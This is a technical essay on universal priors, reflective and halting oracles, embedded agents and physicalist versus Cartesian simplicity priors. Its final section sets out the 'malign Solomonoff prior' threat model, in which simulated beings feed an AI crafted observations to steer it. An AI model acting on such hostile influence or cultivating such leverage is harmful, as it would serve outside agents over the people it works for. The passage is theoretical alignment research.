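Let r be a program that outputs 1 if a certain distant digit of π is a 7, and 0 otherwise. Nobody has calculated the digit. A ticket pays $1 if the digit is a 7, and the agent can buy one for 5 cents or sell one for 15 cents. The agent can also pay to run r before deciding whether to buy.

An agent that assigns a probability of exactly 0.1 to r outputting 1 expects to make 5 cents from either trade. If it runs r first and buys only when the output is 1, it expects to make 0.1 × 95 = 9.5 cents, so it would pay up to 4.5 cents for the calculation. A mature logical inductor would set a price close to 10 cents, although its guarantees concern the long run and don't cover any particular digit on any particular day.

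An agent that leaves the output completely open refuses both trades, since it might lose 5 cents by buying and 85 cents by selling. It also has no reason to run r, because in the worst case the digit is not a 7 and running r gains it nothing. This is consistent with Kosoy's guarantee about programs that take no resources to run, because the worst case here is zero whether or not the agent knows the output. If the agent could instead win $1 for naming r's output correctly and lose $1 for a wrong answer, running r would secure the dollar in every case, so even this agent would pay to run it.

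The approaches can be combined, because Knightian uncertainty only requires the distributions in the set to disagree about the output, not to cover every probability from 0 to 1. Suppose the agent puts the probability that r outputs 1 somewhere between 0.06 and 0.2. The two inequalities from the proof become u + v₀ ≤ 0.94 and u + v₁ ≤ 0.2. For a full distribution, adding them gives u ≤ 0.14, the width of the interval. The next table compares the three agents before anyone runs r, again assuming that nothing else in the world depends on it. The last column counts only full distributions.

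| Probability that r outputs 1 | Buys at 5 cents | Sells at 15 cents | Most it would pay to run r before deciding whether to buy | Highest probability that r is not running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.1 | Yes | Yes | 4.5 cents | 0 |
| Between 0.06 and 0.2 | Yes | No | 4.7 cents | 0.14 |
| Between 0 and 1 | No | No | Nothing | 1 |

The oracle construction can express the middle row. A machine that prints tables can use coin tosses to list 1 as r's output with probability 0.06, list 0 with probability 0.8, and otherwise copy the oracle's answer. The simplicity prior therefore includes such hypotheses, and gives them less weight the more bits it takes to specify the two limits.

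However, combining the approaches in this way has a strange side effect. Suppose the agent calculates thousands of other digits and finds that about a tenth of them are 7s. It will then bet best on further digits by using hypotheses with narrow intervals around 0.1. But the narrower the interval, the less it allows for the possibility that r does not run. So as the agent learns how often 7s occur, it comes to act as if the world were already computing a digit that nobody has looked at.

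The conflict is explicit in the later version of the theory. According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, an agent can have imperfect information about a program r that does not run. For example, it can conclude that an experience would be unpleasant without simulating the experience in detail. Such information excludes some outputs altogether. The definition requires a hypothesis to allow each remaining output to have all of the probability, so a hypothesis cannot combine r not running with a probability of 0.1 that its output is 1.

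One possible solution is to apply the bridge transform to the hypothesis of complete ignorance and use the probability of 0.1 only afterwards, when calculating expected losses. The agent could then bet on the digit like a logical inductor and still allow for the possibility that nothing in the world computes it. The resulting beliefs would violate the later version's definition of a hypothesis, so this would require a new definition that separates what the agent expects a program to output from what the world encodes about it.

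## Halting oracles and reflective oracles

Some universal priors use machines whose oracles give a definite answer to each question, or a definite probability for each answer. Every program therefore expresses a single distribution, as in Solomonoff's construction. These priors might help when the world contains something that no program can compute, or other agents as powerful as the one making the predictions. Solomonoff's prior handles both situations badly.

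### Meeting a halting oracle

Suppose an agent finds a box that goes through all programs in a fixed order, showing 1 for each program that halts and 0 for each that runs forever. No Turing machine computes all these answers, so the universal prior gives probability zero to the box always being right.

The agent's forecasts can still be very good. If you know how many of the first n programs halt, you can find out which ones do by running them all until that many have stopped. A program that computes the first million answers this way needs only n and the count, about 20 bits each, plus some overhead. By dominance, the total log loss of ξ on these answers is at most the length of that program, probably a few hundred bits. A forecaster that gave each answer a probability of 1/2 would have a total log loss of a million bits.

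A box that showed the binary digits of Chaitin's Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts, would be much harder to predict. An ordinary machine needs a program of about n bits to print the first n digits of Ω. The universal prior therefore loses about one bit per digit, and no computable forecaster can beat it by more than a fixed amount.

The agent can also use a box it can't predict. If the halting box shows 0 for a program, that program will never halt when run. A short program in the prior can predict this from the box's display alone, so the agent can come to rely on the box as a halting oracle, even though none of its hypotheses lists all the answers in advance.

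### The Berry paradox

In an online discussion with Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky, Abram Demski went further, asking for a prior that could explicitly recognize a halting oracle, given enough evidence. Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, agreed that a prior should not assume a computable universe, but argued that no prior can cover every universe that has a short description.

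Berry's paradox concerns the smallest whole number that no phrase of a given length can define. If that description fits within the given length, it defines the number after all. Dai's version replaces definability with probability. Let P be any probability distribution over the whole numbers, and let x be the smallest number with a probability below 1/3^^^3, where 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion 3s. Anyone who can define P can define x in one more sentence. A prior that favours short descriptions should therefore give x a reasonable probability, but P gives it almost none.

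Demski asked whether the argument needs the assumption that probability depends only on description length. Dai replied with a version based on dominance. For each n, let x_n be the first number to which P assigns a probability below 1/3^^^n. A rival distribution P′ gives x_n probability 1/3^n and distributes the remaining probability in proportion to P. As n grows, the ratio of P′(x_n) to P(x_n) exceeds every constant, so P does not dominate P′. Defining P′ requires a language that can describe P, which may be stronger than the language that defines P. Every proposed universal prior therefore fails to dominate some distribution defined in such a language.

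Yudkowsky replied that the universal prior is meant to match every computable way of predicting the universe, and that this does not require the universe itself to be computable. Someone who suspects that physics is uncomputable still has to calculate predictions, and if their method is computable, it is one of the programs in the prior. By the bound on log loss, ξ can never fall behind this person by more than the length of that program. Dai's rival P′ is not a counterexample, because P′ is not computable when P is the universal prior.

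Dai then looked for computable strategies that beat the universal prior in some other way. In one example, a being with a hypercomputer works out which bit is more likely under ξ and always outputs the other one. A predictor that guesses the likelier bit is wrong every time, while the strategy "always guess 0" is right infinitely often.

Yudkowsky answered that the forecasts of ξ would approach one half, so ξ would lose only a finite amount compared with a program that treats the bits as coin tosses. Each time ξ gives the correct bit a probability of ½ − δ, its log loss is at least 2δ/ln 2 bits greater than that program's. If the program is 20 bits long, the bound on log loss limits the total excess to 20 bits, so the values of δ add up to at most 10 × ln 2, or about 6.9, over the entire sequence. A bettor who relies on ξ but bets only when it gives some bit a probability of at least 51%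 would lose at most 693 bets.

Dai's other example has no adversary and uses the busy beaver numbers BB(n), which grow faster than any computable function. In each round, the player bets on 0 or 1. A bet on 1 always pays 2^(−100). A bet on 0 pays 1 in very rare rounds, separated by gaps of BB(1), BB(2), BB(4) and so on, and otherwise pays nothing. After the first few gaps, a person can see that nobody could guess when the next one will end, so they always bet on 1. A player who relies on ξ keeps betting on 0 in rounds whose numbers have simple descriptions, such as twice the length of the last gap, because ξ assigns simple numbers more than a 2^(−100) chance of ending the gap.

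Such a player falls behind without limit. However, fewer than 2^100 rounds in any gap have descriptions shorter than 100 bits, so the player loses less than 1 per gap from these mistakes, while the winnings from betting on 1 during the gap become enormous. Dai concluded that the universal prior is not guaranteed to be best for decisions and that the search for alternatives should continue. The examples support this, but neither contains a computable forecaster that beats ξ on log loss by more than a fixed amount.

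### Worlds that programs can describe but not compute

A prior can cover some uncomputable worlds if its programs may correct what they have printed. For the halting box, a program can print 0 for every entry, run all the programs side by side, and change an entry to 1 when the corresponding program stops. Each entry changes at most once, but nobody can tell in general whether a remaining 0 is final. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber calls a sequence formally describable if some program can print it while changing each digit only finitely often. One such sequence describes a universe whose apparently random events depend on which programs halt.

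Schmidhuber compares machines that can never revise their output, as in Solomonoff's construction, with two more powerful kinds. An enumerable output machine may revise its output only if the new version comes later in dictionary order, and a general machine may revise it freely. The first n digits of Ω take about n bits to describe on an ordinary machine but only about log n bits on an enumerable output machine. Some other strings take about n bits on an enumerable output machine but only about log n on a general one. A prior based on a more powerful machine therefore gives some worlds much more weight.

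For enumerable output machines, Schmidhuber constructs a measure that dominates every other measure in its class, as well as Solomonoff's mixture. But the class of all distributions that a program can approximate with free revisions has no such member. The proof, which Schmidhuber credits to Hutter, resembles Dai's argument. Given any candidate P, divide the strings into blocks, with at least 2n strings in the nth block. A rival Q puts all its probability for a block on the string that P considers least likely, and gives this string n times its probability under P. Since the block has at least 2n strings, Q uses at most half of P's total for the block. But Q exceeds P by a factor of n on that string, so no constant factor works for all blocks. (The full proof also has to handle the fact that a program only ever has estimates of P.)

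Schmidhuber's hierarchy covers more worlds as it allows more kinds of revision, but at its most general level there is no longer a best predictor.

### Why a stronger oracle moves the obstacle

Another way to include uncomputable worlds is to give every program in the prior access to a fixed oracle A, such as a halting oracle. One can then list all the programs and form the mixture ξ_A as before, which dominates every member of the enlarged class.

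However, Kusum points out that the forecasts of ξ_A are never computable from A. If they were, a program in the class could use Putnam's trick of always choosing the less likely bit, and ξ_A would never learn to predict that program, which contradicts dominance.

A machine with a stronger oracle A′, which decides halting for machines that use A, can compute the forecasts of ξ_A. But if the prior includes all programs with access to A′, the new mixture is not computable from A′. The same holds for every stronger oracle built this way, so the mixture is never in the class of programs it predicts.

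This matters if the world contains other predictors. *Reflective Oracles* uses the game of matching pennies to illustrate the problem. Each player chooses heads or tails, and the first player wins if the choices match, while the second wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that know each other's code, they can't both predict correctly, because one would then change its choice. If each simulates the other, neither finishes. A halting oracle does not help, because machines that use one cannot in general predict each other.

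### How randomizing avoids the contradiction

A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by sometimes answering at random. Its definition has to allow for machines that may never finish. Suppose a machine T reads a history, then prints 1 with probability 0.5, prints 0 with probability 0.2, and runs forever with probability 0.3. For this machine and history, the oracle has a fixed number q between 0.5 and 0.8. When someone asks whether T's probability of printing 1 is greater than p, the oracle answers yes if p is less than q and no if p is greater than q. If p equals q, it may answer at random, with any fixed probability of yes.

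In general, if T prints 1 with probability λ(1) and 0 with probability λ(0), the condition is

λ(1) ≤ q ≤ 1 − λ(0).

If T always finishes, the two sides are equal and q is the probability that T prints 1. Otherwise, the oracle divides the missing probability between the outputs 0 and 1. This turns every semimeasure into a probability measure, called its completion. A machine can find q to any accuracy by querying the oracle with p = ½, then ¼ or ¾, and so on, halving the remaining interval each time.

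A machine can query the oracle about whether the machine itself will print 1 with probability greater than ½, and then do the opposite of what the answer predicts. If the oracle answers yes with probability r, the machine prints 1 with probability 1 − r, because it prints 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. If r were less than ½, this probability would exceed ½ and the oracle would have to answer yes every time, which contradicts r < ½. If r were greater than ½, the oracle would have to answer no every time, which is also a contradiction. The only consistent value is r = ½. The machine then prints 1 with probability exactly ½, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

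*Reflective Oracles* proves that some oracle is consistent for all machines at once. The general proof relies on a fixed-point theorem and does not construct the oracle. A more concrete proof covers a finite set of questions about machines that can ask only a limited number of them. It sets up a game with one player for each question, in which the players' equilibrium strategies are the probabilities with which the oracle should answer yes.

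*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* shows that a program can approximate a reflective oracle. The program works with partial oracles, which answer only the first k questions on a list and use probabilities that are multiples of 2^(−k). To check a partial oracle, the program runs each machine in those questions for k steps and tests whether the answers are consistent so far. It then tries to extend the partial oracle to the next question, and backtracks if no consistent extension exists. There are only finitely many options at each stage, so the program backtracks to any given stage only finitely often. The oracle is therefore limit computable, meaning that the program's answers eventually settle, though nobody can tell when.

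This also explains why a reflective oracle cannot decide halting. If a machine could use the oracle to decide halting, it could also compute the limit of the approximations, and therefore the oracle's answer to any question about the machine itself. It could then do the opposite of that answer without randomizing, which no reflective oracle allows. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends the construction from bits to larger alphabets and shows that the oracle can still be limit computable.

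### A predictor inside its own class

With a reflective oracle O, the completions of all machines form a class of true probability measures. This class contains every computable measure, and one can list its members by listing the machines, so the construction works without semimeasures.

As in the universal prior, each measure ν in the class gets the weight 2^(−K(ν)). A machine with access to O can approximate the weighted sum from below, and the completion of such a machine is a predictor ξ_O that satisfies

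ξ_O(x) ≥ Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x).

So ξ_O belongs to the class and dominates every member. Its forecasts can be computed from O to any desired accuracy, whereas the forecasts of ξ_A cannot be computed from A.

Putnam's argument, applied to ξ_O, uses a machine D that queries the oracle about whether ξ_O gives the next bit a probability above ½ of being 1, and prints the less likely bit. Whenever the forecast differs from ½, D's next bit is certain, and ξ_O loses more than one bit on it. But ξ_O dominates D, so on average this can happen at most K(D) times. In all other rounds the forecast is exactly ½, and the oracle answers D's query at random, with whatever probability keeps the forecast consistent.

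An agent can choose its actions in a similar way. Suppose action 1 has an expected utility of 0.8 and action 0 has one of 0.6. The agent describes a machine that prints 1 with probability (0.8 − 0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.6, and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than ½. The answer is yes exactly when action 1 is better, and it may be random when the two are equally good. The agent doesn't have to simulate anyone, so two agents can reason about each other without an endless regress. *Reflective Oracles* proves that agents who choose this way and know how their actions affect the outcome play a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, for example, each chooses heads half the time.

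A game may have several equilibria, and for each one there is a reflective oracle that makes the agents play it. The definition of a reflective oracle therefore does not determine which equilibrium the agents play. The agents must also all use the same oracle, which is a much stronger form of coordination than knowing the same mathematics.

These agents offer a solution to the grain of truth problem, which Kosoy's older post tried to solve with open oracles. The best policy for an agent that plans with ξ_O is computable with O, so another agent of the same kind has a correct hypothesis about it. Wyeth and colleagues say that the 2016 solution was not fully proved for the original version of the problem, which concerns Bayesian players in a known repeated game, and they supply a complete proof.

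Players who don't know what game they are playing may fail to reach an equilibrium even if their priors include a correct hypothesis. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* gives an example in which two players play matching pennies without knowing the rules. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads. Each has a prior that gives high probability to never receiving reward again if it departs from its habit. The first player wins two thirds of the time and the second one third, so neither finds experimenting worth the risk, and they never reach an equilibrium. They do approach one if they use Thompson sampling, in which each player repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and follows the best policy for it.

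### Learning partial rules with single probabilities

The ordinary universal prior can fail to learn that every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it. Kusum proves that ξ_O learns this rule and a large family of others, and bounds the total error.

The theorem covers any rule that a program can express as a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the probability that the next bit is 1, given the history. For the machine that breaks down with a probability between 0.3 and 0.6, the limits are always 0.3 and 0.6. For the even-bit rule, both limits equal the previous bit at even positions. At odd positions they are 0 and 1, which allow any probability. The true distribution can be any distribution within the limits, including one that no program can compute.

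The proof compares ξ_O with a corrected version, ν, which uses the forecast of ξ_O when it lies between the limits and the nearer limit otherwise. The forecasts of ξ_O are computable with O, so those of ν are too, and ν therefore belongs to the class that ξ_O dominates. The same proof does not work for the ordinary universal prior, because its forecasts are not computable and the corrected version may lie outside its class.

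Because ξ_O dominates ν, its total log loss exceeds that of ν by at most K + C bits, where K is the length of the shortest program that computes the limits and C is a constant independent of the rule.

Whenever ν corrects a forecast, its expected loss is lower than that of ξ_O. Suppose ξ_O gives a breakdown a probability of 0.2, and ν raises this to 0.3, the lower limit of the interval. The correction reduces the expected loss by about 0.041 bits if the true probability is 0.3, and by about 0.27 bits if it is 0.6. The true probability is always at the limit or beyond it, so moving the forecast to the limit brings it closer to the true probability. The reduction is therefore at least the relative entropy between the corrected and the original forecast, which is the reduction if the corrected forecast equals the true probability. By Pinsker's inequality, this is at least 2d²/ln 2 bits, where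 d is the distance between the original forecast and the interval.

The expected savings over the whole sequence cannot exceed K + C bits, so

E[Σ d²] ≤ (K + C) × (ln 2)/2,

where E stands for the expected value under the true distribution and the sum runs over all forecasts. The expected number of forecasts that miss the interval by more than ε is then at most

(K + C) × (ln 2)/(2ε²).

Suppose K + C is 100 bits. Each error larger than 0.1 uses up at least 0.0289 of those bits, so the expected number of such errors is at most about 3,466. For errors larger than 0.01, the limit rises to about 347,000. These limits hold over an infinite sequence, so the errors converge to zero with probability one. The theorem does not determine when the errors will occur, and they may be far apart.

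If the two limits are equal, the rule specifies an exact probability. The theorem therefore covers the probabilistic rules that Lattimore and colleagues asked about, though only for ξ_O, not for the normalized universal prior. Kusum also extends the theorem to rules about the next m bits together, which multiplies the bound by m and adds about log₂ m bits to the description.

Kosoy's forecasting theorem covers more kinds of incomplete models than Kusum's, but it gives no rate of convergence and applies to a purpose-built forecaster. Kusum's theorem covers only limits that a program can compute, but it gives an explicit bound and applies to a predictor that mixes ordinary distributions, weighted by simplicity.

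Kusum proves that ξ_O is calibrated on every sequence, even for the bits that a rule leaves open. For example, if ξ_O makes infinitely many forecasts well inside the range from 0.6 to 0.7, the proportion of these bits that are 1 gets arbitrarily close to that range, where forecasts near the ends of the range count for less. The proof again uses comparison hypotheses. If the proportion stayed too high, a hypothesis that raised these forecasts slightly would gain on ξ_O without limit, which dominance rules out.

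These proofs work because every hypothesis computable from ξ_O's forecasts belongs to ξ_O's class. Kusum also constructs an equally dominant predictor for which the converse holds, so every hypothesis in the class is computable from its forecasts. Its forecasts for certain special histories encode the information needed to compute them, and at most one of these histories occurs in any sequence. It is unknown whether every hypothesis in the class is also computable from ξ_O's forecasts.

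### Do partial rules still need sets?

Kusum's theorem weakens one argument for set-valued hypotheses. An agent with a reflective oracle can learn a partial rule even if all its hypotheses are single distributions. The theorem's statement refers to the set of distributions that respect the limits, but the predictor doesn't need to represent that set.

The argument about decisions still applies. Suppose someone sees the agent's guess for each odd bit, sets the bit to the opposite, and offers the bet that Omega offered Bob, in which a right guess wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. If the agent always guesses the likelier bit, its forecasts for the odd bits must approach one half, because ξ_O also dominates a hypothesis that treats only the odd bits as coin tosses. The agent therefore accepts the bet, as Bob did, and loses $1 every time. Calibration does not prevent these losses, because it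 concerns how often 1s occur, not how often the agent guesses right.

A reflective oracle does protect the agent from opponents that have only the same oracle. When the two bits are equally likely, the agent can let the oracle choose, and an opponent that asks the same question gets a separate random answer, so it can't know the guess in advance. The case for sets is therefore strongest when the world contains something more powerful than the agent. That is always possible for a real agent, which has limited computing power and couldn't consult a reflective oracle anyway.

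### Agents that predict their own actions

Ordinary AIXI predicts its observations but treats its own actions as choices made from outside the world. A natural change is to use one distribution to predict both actions and observations. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines what happens if that distribution is the ordinary universal prior.

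They consider an environment in which the reward at each step is 1 if the agent's action was 1, and 0 otherwise. The rewards then repeat the actions just as even bits repeat odd ones, so for some sequences of actions the joint predictor fails to learn this very simple environment. Normalization solves the problem for deterministic environments. It is also unknown whether the agent would ever choose the actions that cause the failure, but nothing rules them out, because the agent's choices are harder to compute than any hypothesis in its class.

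Reflective oracles remove this mismatch. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses them to build agents whose hypotheses, called universes, predict both the agent's actions and its observations. The prior gives simpler universes more weight and includes universes that contain the agent and others like it. The agents can therefore form correct expectations about each other, including what the others expect of them.

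Such a prior favours universes in which agents resemble each other. If a policy takes 50 bits to describe, adding a second agent with the same policy may take only a few more bits, while adding one with an unrelated policy of the same length takes about 50 more. An agent's own actions are then evidence about what others will do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that under a Solomonoff prior, an agent's policy and its environment always share some information.

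This affects how the agents play the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If an agent believes that the other player will make the same choice with probability p, whatever that choice is, it expects 3p from cooperating and 5(1 − p) + p = 5 − 4p from defecting. It therefore cooperates if p is greater than 5/7. An agent that treated its choice as independent of the other player's would always defect.

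Anyone who thinks an agent should consider only what its action causes will reject this reasoning, since cooperating does not make the other player cooperate. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defends it as the rational way for an agent to think about a world it is part of. It also proves that such agents, if they have correct hypotheses about each other, play nearly best responses to their beliefs. This is weaker than a Nash equilibrium, since those beliefs may be wrong about actions that nobody takes.

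These embedded agents and Kosoy's physicalist agents both have to predict their own behaviour. An embedded agent predicts a stream of its own actions and observations, so its hypotheses take for granted which stream is its own. A physicalist agent has to work this out by asking where the world runs its program. Wyeth and Hutter call infra-Bayesian physicalism a more extreme departure from AIXI and leave it aside. They prefer reflective oracles, partly because an agent that uses a limit-computable one can act on approximations that improve with time. They think the main limitation is that the approach still assumes unlimited computing power.

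### What each oracle settles

The difference from Kosoy's proposal shows in how a machine would print the output of a program r. Suppose r outputs 0, outputs 1, or never halts. With a halting oracle, the machine checks whether r halts, then runs r if it does and prints 0 if it doesn't. With a reflective oracle, the machine prints 1 with the probability q that the oracle assigns to r. With Kosoy's oracle, the machine looks up r's entry in an unspecified table.

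| Oracle | What the machine prints if r outputs 1 | What the machine prints if r never halts |
|---|---|---|
| Halting oracle | 1 | 0 |
| Reflective oracle | 1 | 1 with a definite probability, which depends on the oracle |
| Kosoy's open oracle | 0 or 1, with no probabilities | 0 or 1, with no probabilities |

Only Kosoy's oracle leaves r's output undetermined. If r halts, the halting oracle and the reflective oracle both determine its output, so an agent that could consult either would have no uncertainty about r. If r never halts, a reflective oracle still supplies an answer, much as Kosoy and Appel's tables do, but gives it a definite probability.

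For this reason, an agent cannot use any of the predictors in this section to learn which computations the world runs. ξ_O predicts only the next bit. Even if the machines printed tables and physical states instead of bits, each machine would still define a single distribution, and under the bridge transform, the world would count as running every program.

Adding unspecified bits to a machine with a reflective oracle would make its hypothesis a set again. But the machine would then have no single probability of printing 1, so the question a reflective oracle answers would no longer be well defined. A prior that combined the two kinds of oracle would need a new definition of consistent answers.

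## Simplicity of physical laws or simplicity of observations

Whichever oracle a prior uses, its programs can describe either a stream of observations, as in the universal prior, or a world, as in Kosoy and Appel's theory. The main argument for describing a world starts from Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, which physicists have applied successfully to the laws of nature. But the laws alone don't predict what a particular camera will record, so a Cartesian hypothesis, which describes observations, also needs a bridge rule connecting the laws to those observations. Kosoy and Appel expect this rule to take more bits than the laws. If so, a Cartesian simplicity prior mostly penalizes complexity in the agent's place in the world, and there is no reason to expect that place to be simple.

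### What a bridge rule costs

A bridge rule translates the basic quantities of a physical theory, such as the values of quantum fields, into pixels on the agent's camera, and translates the agent's decisions into signals to its motors. To do this, the rule has to pick out one machine on one planet and describe how its sensors work. Kosoy and Appel add that a rule for reading observations off a random clump of dust would be about as long. Before seeing any evidence, a Cartesian agent therefore considers being a clump of dust about as plausible as being a robot.

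Others agree that some such addition is necessary. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, argued that theories of ever larger worlds eventually lose all predictive power unless they include the observer's location. According to *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014), Hutter's rule is to minimize the combined length of the theory and the instructions for locating the observer. For example, a very short program can count up in binary forever, and its output contains every stream of n bits. But it generally takes about n bits to specify where a given stream begins, so the complete theory is no shorter than the data.

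Hutter thus welcomes the penalty that Kosoy and Appel want to remove, because it counts against worlds that contain too much to allow any predictions. Physicalist agents don't need this penalty, because worlds that run them on nearly every history have little influence on their choice of policy.

The claim that the bridge rule is longer than the laws is only an estimate, since nobody has written out either in full. Kosoy and Appel also concede that the rule is short compared with a description of the universe's exact state. But in a prior built from oracle machines, a program can take the initial state from unspecified bits instead of describing it. It cannot do the same for the bridge rule, because the agent might then be reading any part of the world, and the hypothesis would predict almost nothing about the agent's observations. The bridge rule could therefore be the longest part of a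 Cartesian hypothesis.

It is less clear that a physicalist prior avoids the added description length. To link the agent's computer to the table of program outputs, a machine in the oracle construction may have to describe where the computer is, and the construction does not yet provide a shorter way.

### Covering the camera

Suppose someone throws a towel over the agent's camera, so that every pixel turns black. A Cartesian prior includes the hypothesis that physics is ordinary until this happens, and that from then on the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, has a different value. Very short code can test whether every pixel is black. If the test and the new value add 20 bits, the hypothesis has about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics. This ratio stays the same until the camera first goes dark, because the two hypotheses make the same predictions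 until then.

The same exception is extremely complicated as a statement about physics, because the laws would have to specify one particular camera, an arrangement of an enormous number of particles with no special role in nature. A physicalist hypothesis could instead make the exception depend on the agent's program receiving a black image, but Kosoy and Appel estimate that this would add about as many bits as the agent's source code contains. If the code is 10,000 bits long, the weight falls by a factor of 2^10,000 instead of 2^20.

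Kosoy and Appel conclude that a Cartesian agent would be highly uncertain about what happens after such an event, but with these numbers that overstates the problem. A one-in-a-million chance matters only if the stakes are very unequal, and the agent drops the hypothesis once the camera has been covered and nothing has changed. The prior contains many similar exceptions, triggered by an all-white image or by the ten-thousandth observation, but the bound on log loss limits their combined effect on the agent's forecasts. The example shows that the Cartesian prior measures a different kind of simplicity from the one physicists rely on, but not that it predicts badly.

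The same problem can arise with values. If each physicalist hypothesis came with a translation from its physics into facts about paperclips, a short addition to the hypothesis could make the fine-structure constant double once all paperclips were red. This is one reason Kosoy and Appel define losses in terms of computations.

### Explaining the agent's own existence

The theory of evolution explains how people came to exist, and most people count this in its favour. The theory also makes useful predictions, for example that heavy use of antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria. Kosoy and Appel argue that a Cartesian agent can't reason this way about its own origin, because it takes its existence for granted and so has nothing to explain.

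A physicalist agent gives more influence to hypotheses that make its existence likely. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weights, but the agent exists with probability 0.9 under the first and 0.01 under the second. If a decision changes the loss by the same amount whenever the agent exists, the first hypothesis counts 90 times as much in the choice of policy.

Kosoy's claim to Filan that Cartesian agents are incapable of reasoning about what led to their existence seems too strong. A Cartesian hypothesis can simulate the world from long before anyone built the agent, with a bridge rule that starts reading later. If evolution occurs in the simulation, the hypothesis can predict resistant bacteria. It can also gain weight by explaining the agent. If its laws produce many machines with the same observations, many bridge rules fit the data, and their weights add up. But the weights of all possible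 rules sum to at most one, so if the shortest rule that fits takes b bits, additional machines can increase the total by a factor of at most 2^b.

### Paying the cost once

A defender of the universal prior can accept that bridge rules are long and reply that their length adds to the bound on the agent's total log loss only once. A 1,000-bit rule adds at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is far less than a camera delivers in a single frame.

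Kosoy and Appel raise this objection themselves and answer that learning time can grow much faster than description length. In their example, an agent has to enter a password and learns nothing from a wrong attempt except that it was wrong. Each additional binary digit adds one bit to the description but doubles the number of possible passwords. On average, the agent needs about half a million attempts for 20 digits and about 550 billion for 40. Practical algorithms also need more computing time when the right hypothesis is complex, because they have to test more candidates.

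A bridge rule is probably easier to learn than a password. Every observation provides some information about the agent's sensors, and the agent can move each motor and watch what happens. The password game is hard because a nearly correct guess earns nothing.

However, the bound on log loss covers only forecasts of what the agent observes, and an agent also needs to predict what would happen if it acted differently. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that even a universal prior can get these predictions wrong. For any computable policy, some choice of universal machine gives a prior under which AIXI follows that policy unless the policy's expected future rewards fall too close to zero. The agent expects any departure from the policy to be disastrous, so it keeps following the policy and doesn't discover its mistake.

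Kosoy and Appel's other reply concerns rare but very harmful mistakes. The universal prior quickly discards hypotheses that predict badly, but the remaining ones may agree about almost everything, so evidence that distinguishes them arrives slowly. A hypothesis that is wrong about a single important event can remain until that event occurs, when one bad decision may do irreversible damage.

### Does the universal prior already contain physicalism?

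A more general objection is that AIXI should, it seems, do roughly as well as a selfish physicalist agent. One can turn the physicalist agent into a Cartesian one by working out which histories the world runs the agent on under each physicalist hypothesis, and treating these as predictions about its observations. This gives a somewhat peculiar prior over observations, but it is computable, and the universal prior dominates every computable prior.

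Kosoy and Appel reply that dominance guarantees little here, because the constant depends on the agent's source code. The translation has to include the code in order to determine where the world runs it. (If a hypothesis allows several versions of the agent with different experiences, the translation needs the loss function too.) A highly intelligent agent cannot have very short code, according to the measure of intelligence that Kosoy and Appel define. Let G* be the policy that the program G actually follows, and let L(π) be the total loss of a policy π. The physicalist intelligence of G is

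g(G) = −log₂ Pr[L(π) ≤ L(G*)],

where π is a random policy from the baseline distribution.

If the baseline is a simplicity prior, it gives G* a probability of at least about 2^(−K(G)), where K(G) is the length of the shortest program that does the same as G. Since G* does as well as itself, the probability in the definition of g is at least this large, so g(G) ≤ K(G), up to a constant. An agent with 1,000 bits of intelligence therefore needs at least about 1,000 bits of code, and the universal prior gives its physicalist hypotheses a combined weight of roughly 2^(−1,000) or less.

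AIXI is the extreme case. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, note that it has the highest score on Shane Legg's measure of intelligence, which is the sum of an agent's expected rewards across computable environments, weighted towards simpler ones. But AIXI has no value of g, because it is uncomputable and so has no finite source code, which would make a physicalist hypothesis about it infinitely long. For computable agents, g is always finite, though Kosoy and Appel expect to prove that it can be arbitrarily high once they extend the theory to an infinite time horizon.

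An agent could in principle observe enough to overcome a penalty of 1,000 bits. But a physicalist hypothesis and a Cartesian one with a good bridge rule usually make the same predictions, so the agent gets evidence for one over the other only in unusual situations, such as when someone covers the camera.

Translating in the other direction adds just as much complexity. To express a Cartesian hypothesis in physicalist form, Kosoy and Appel treat the agent's action on each history as a program in R, and the complete record of actions and observations as the physical state. This again involves the agent's source code, so an intelligent physicalist agent gives very little weight to the possibility that it is separate from its environment. Universality therefore doesn't favour either prior.

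Kosoy and Appel suggest measuring the length of a hypothesis relative to the agent's source code, so that referring to the code adds almost nothing to the length. For selfish agents, this would make the two priors roughly equivalent. Much of the difference between them may thus come from the length needed to specify the agent's code. The comparison is unresolved for agents with limited computing power. Their code may be short, but the translation might then require a very large environment.

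Some Cartesian agents might also discover physicalism on their own. Kosoy told Filan that an agent with a computer to experiment on may be able to run a short version of its own code. If AIXI's computer had a halting oracle, for instance, AIXI would be a short program on that computer. Kosoy had already warned that the physicalist hypothesis such an agent discovers might itself be an agent with different goals.

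### Worlds that simulate the agent

Bridge rules may also give an advantage to hypotheses that hostile agents have designed. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described this problem in a 2016 blog post, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) expanded on it. Some short programs simulate entire universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in some of these. These beings might want to influence an important AI in another universe and work out that it uses a simplicity prior. They could then simulate what the AI sees and record the results where a short program can find them. In the version Kosoy gave to Filan, the beings record the results in their equivalent of electron spins, which are much easier to describe in terms of basic physics than the pixels of a camera.

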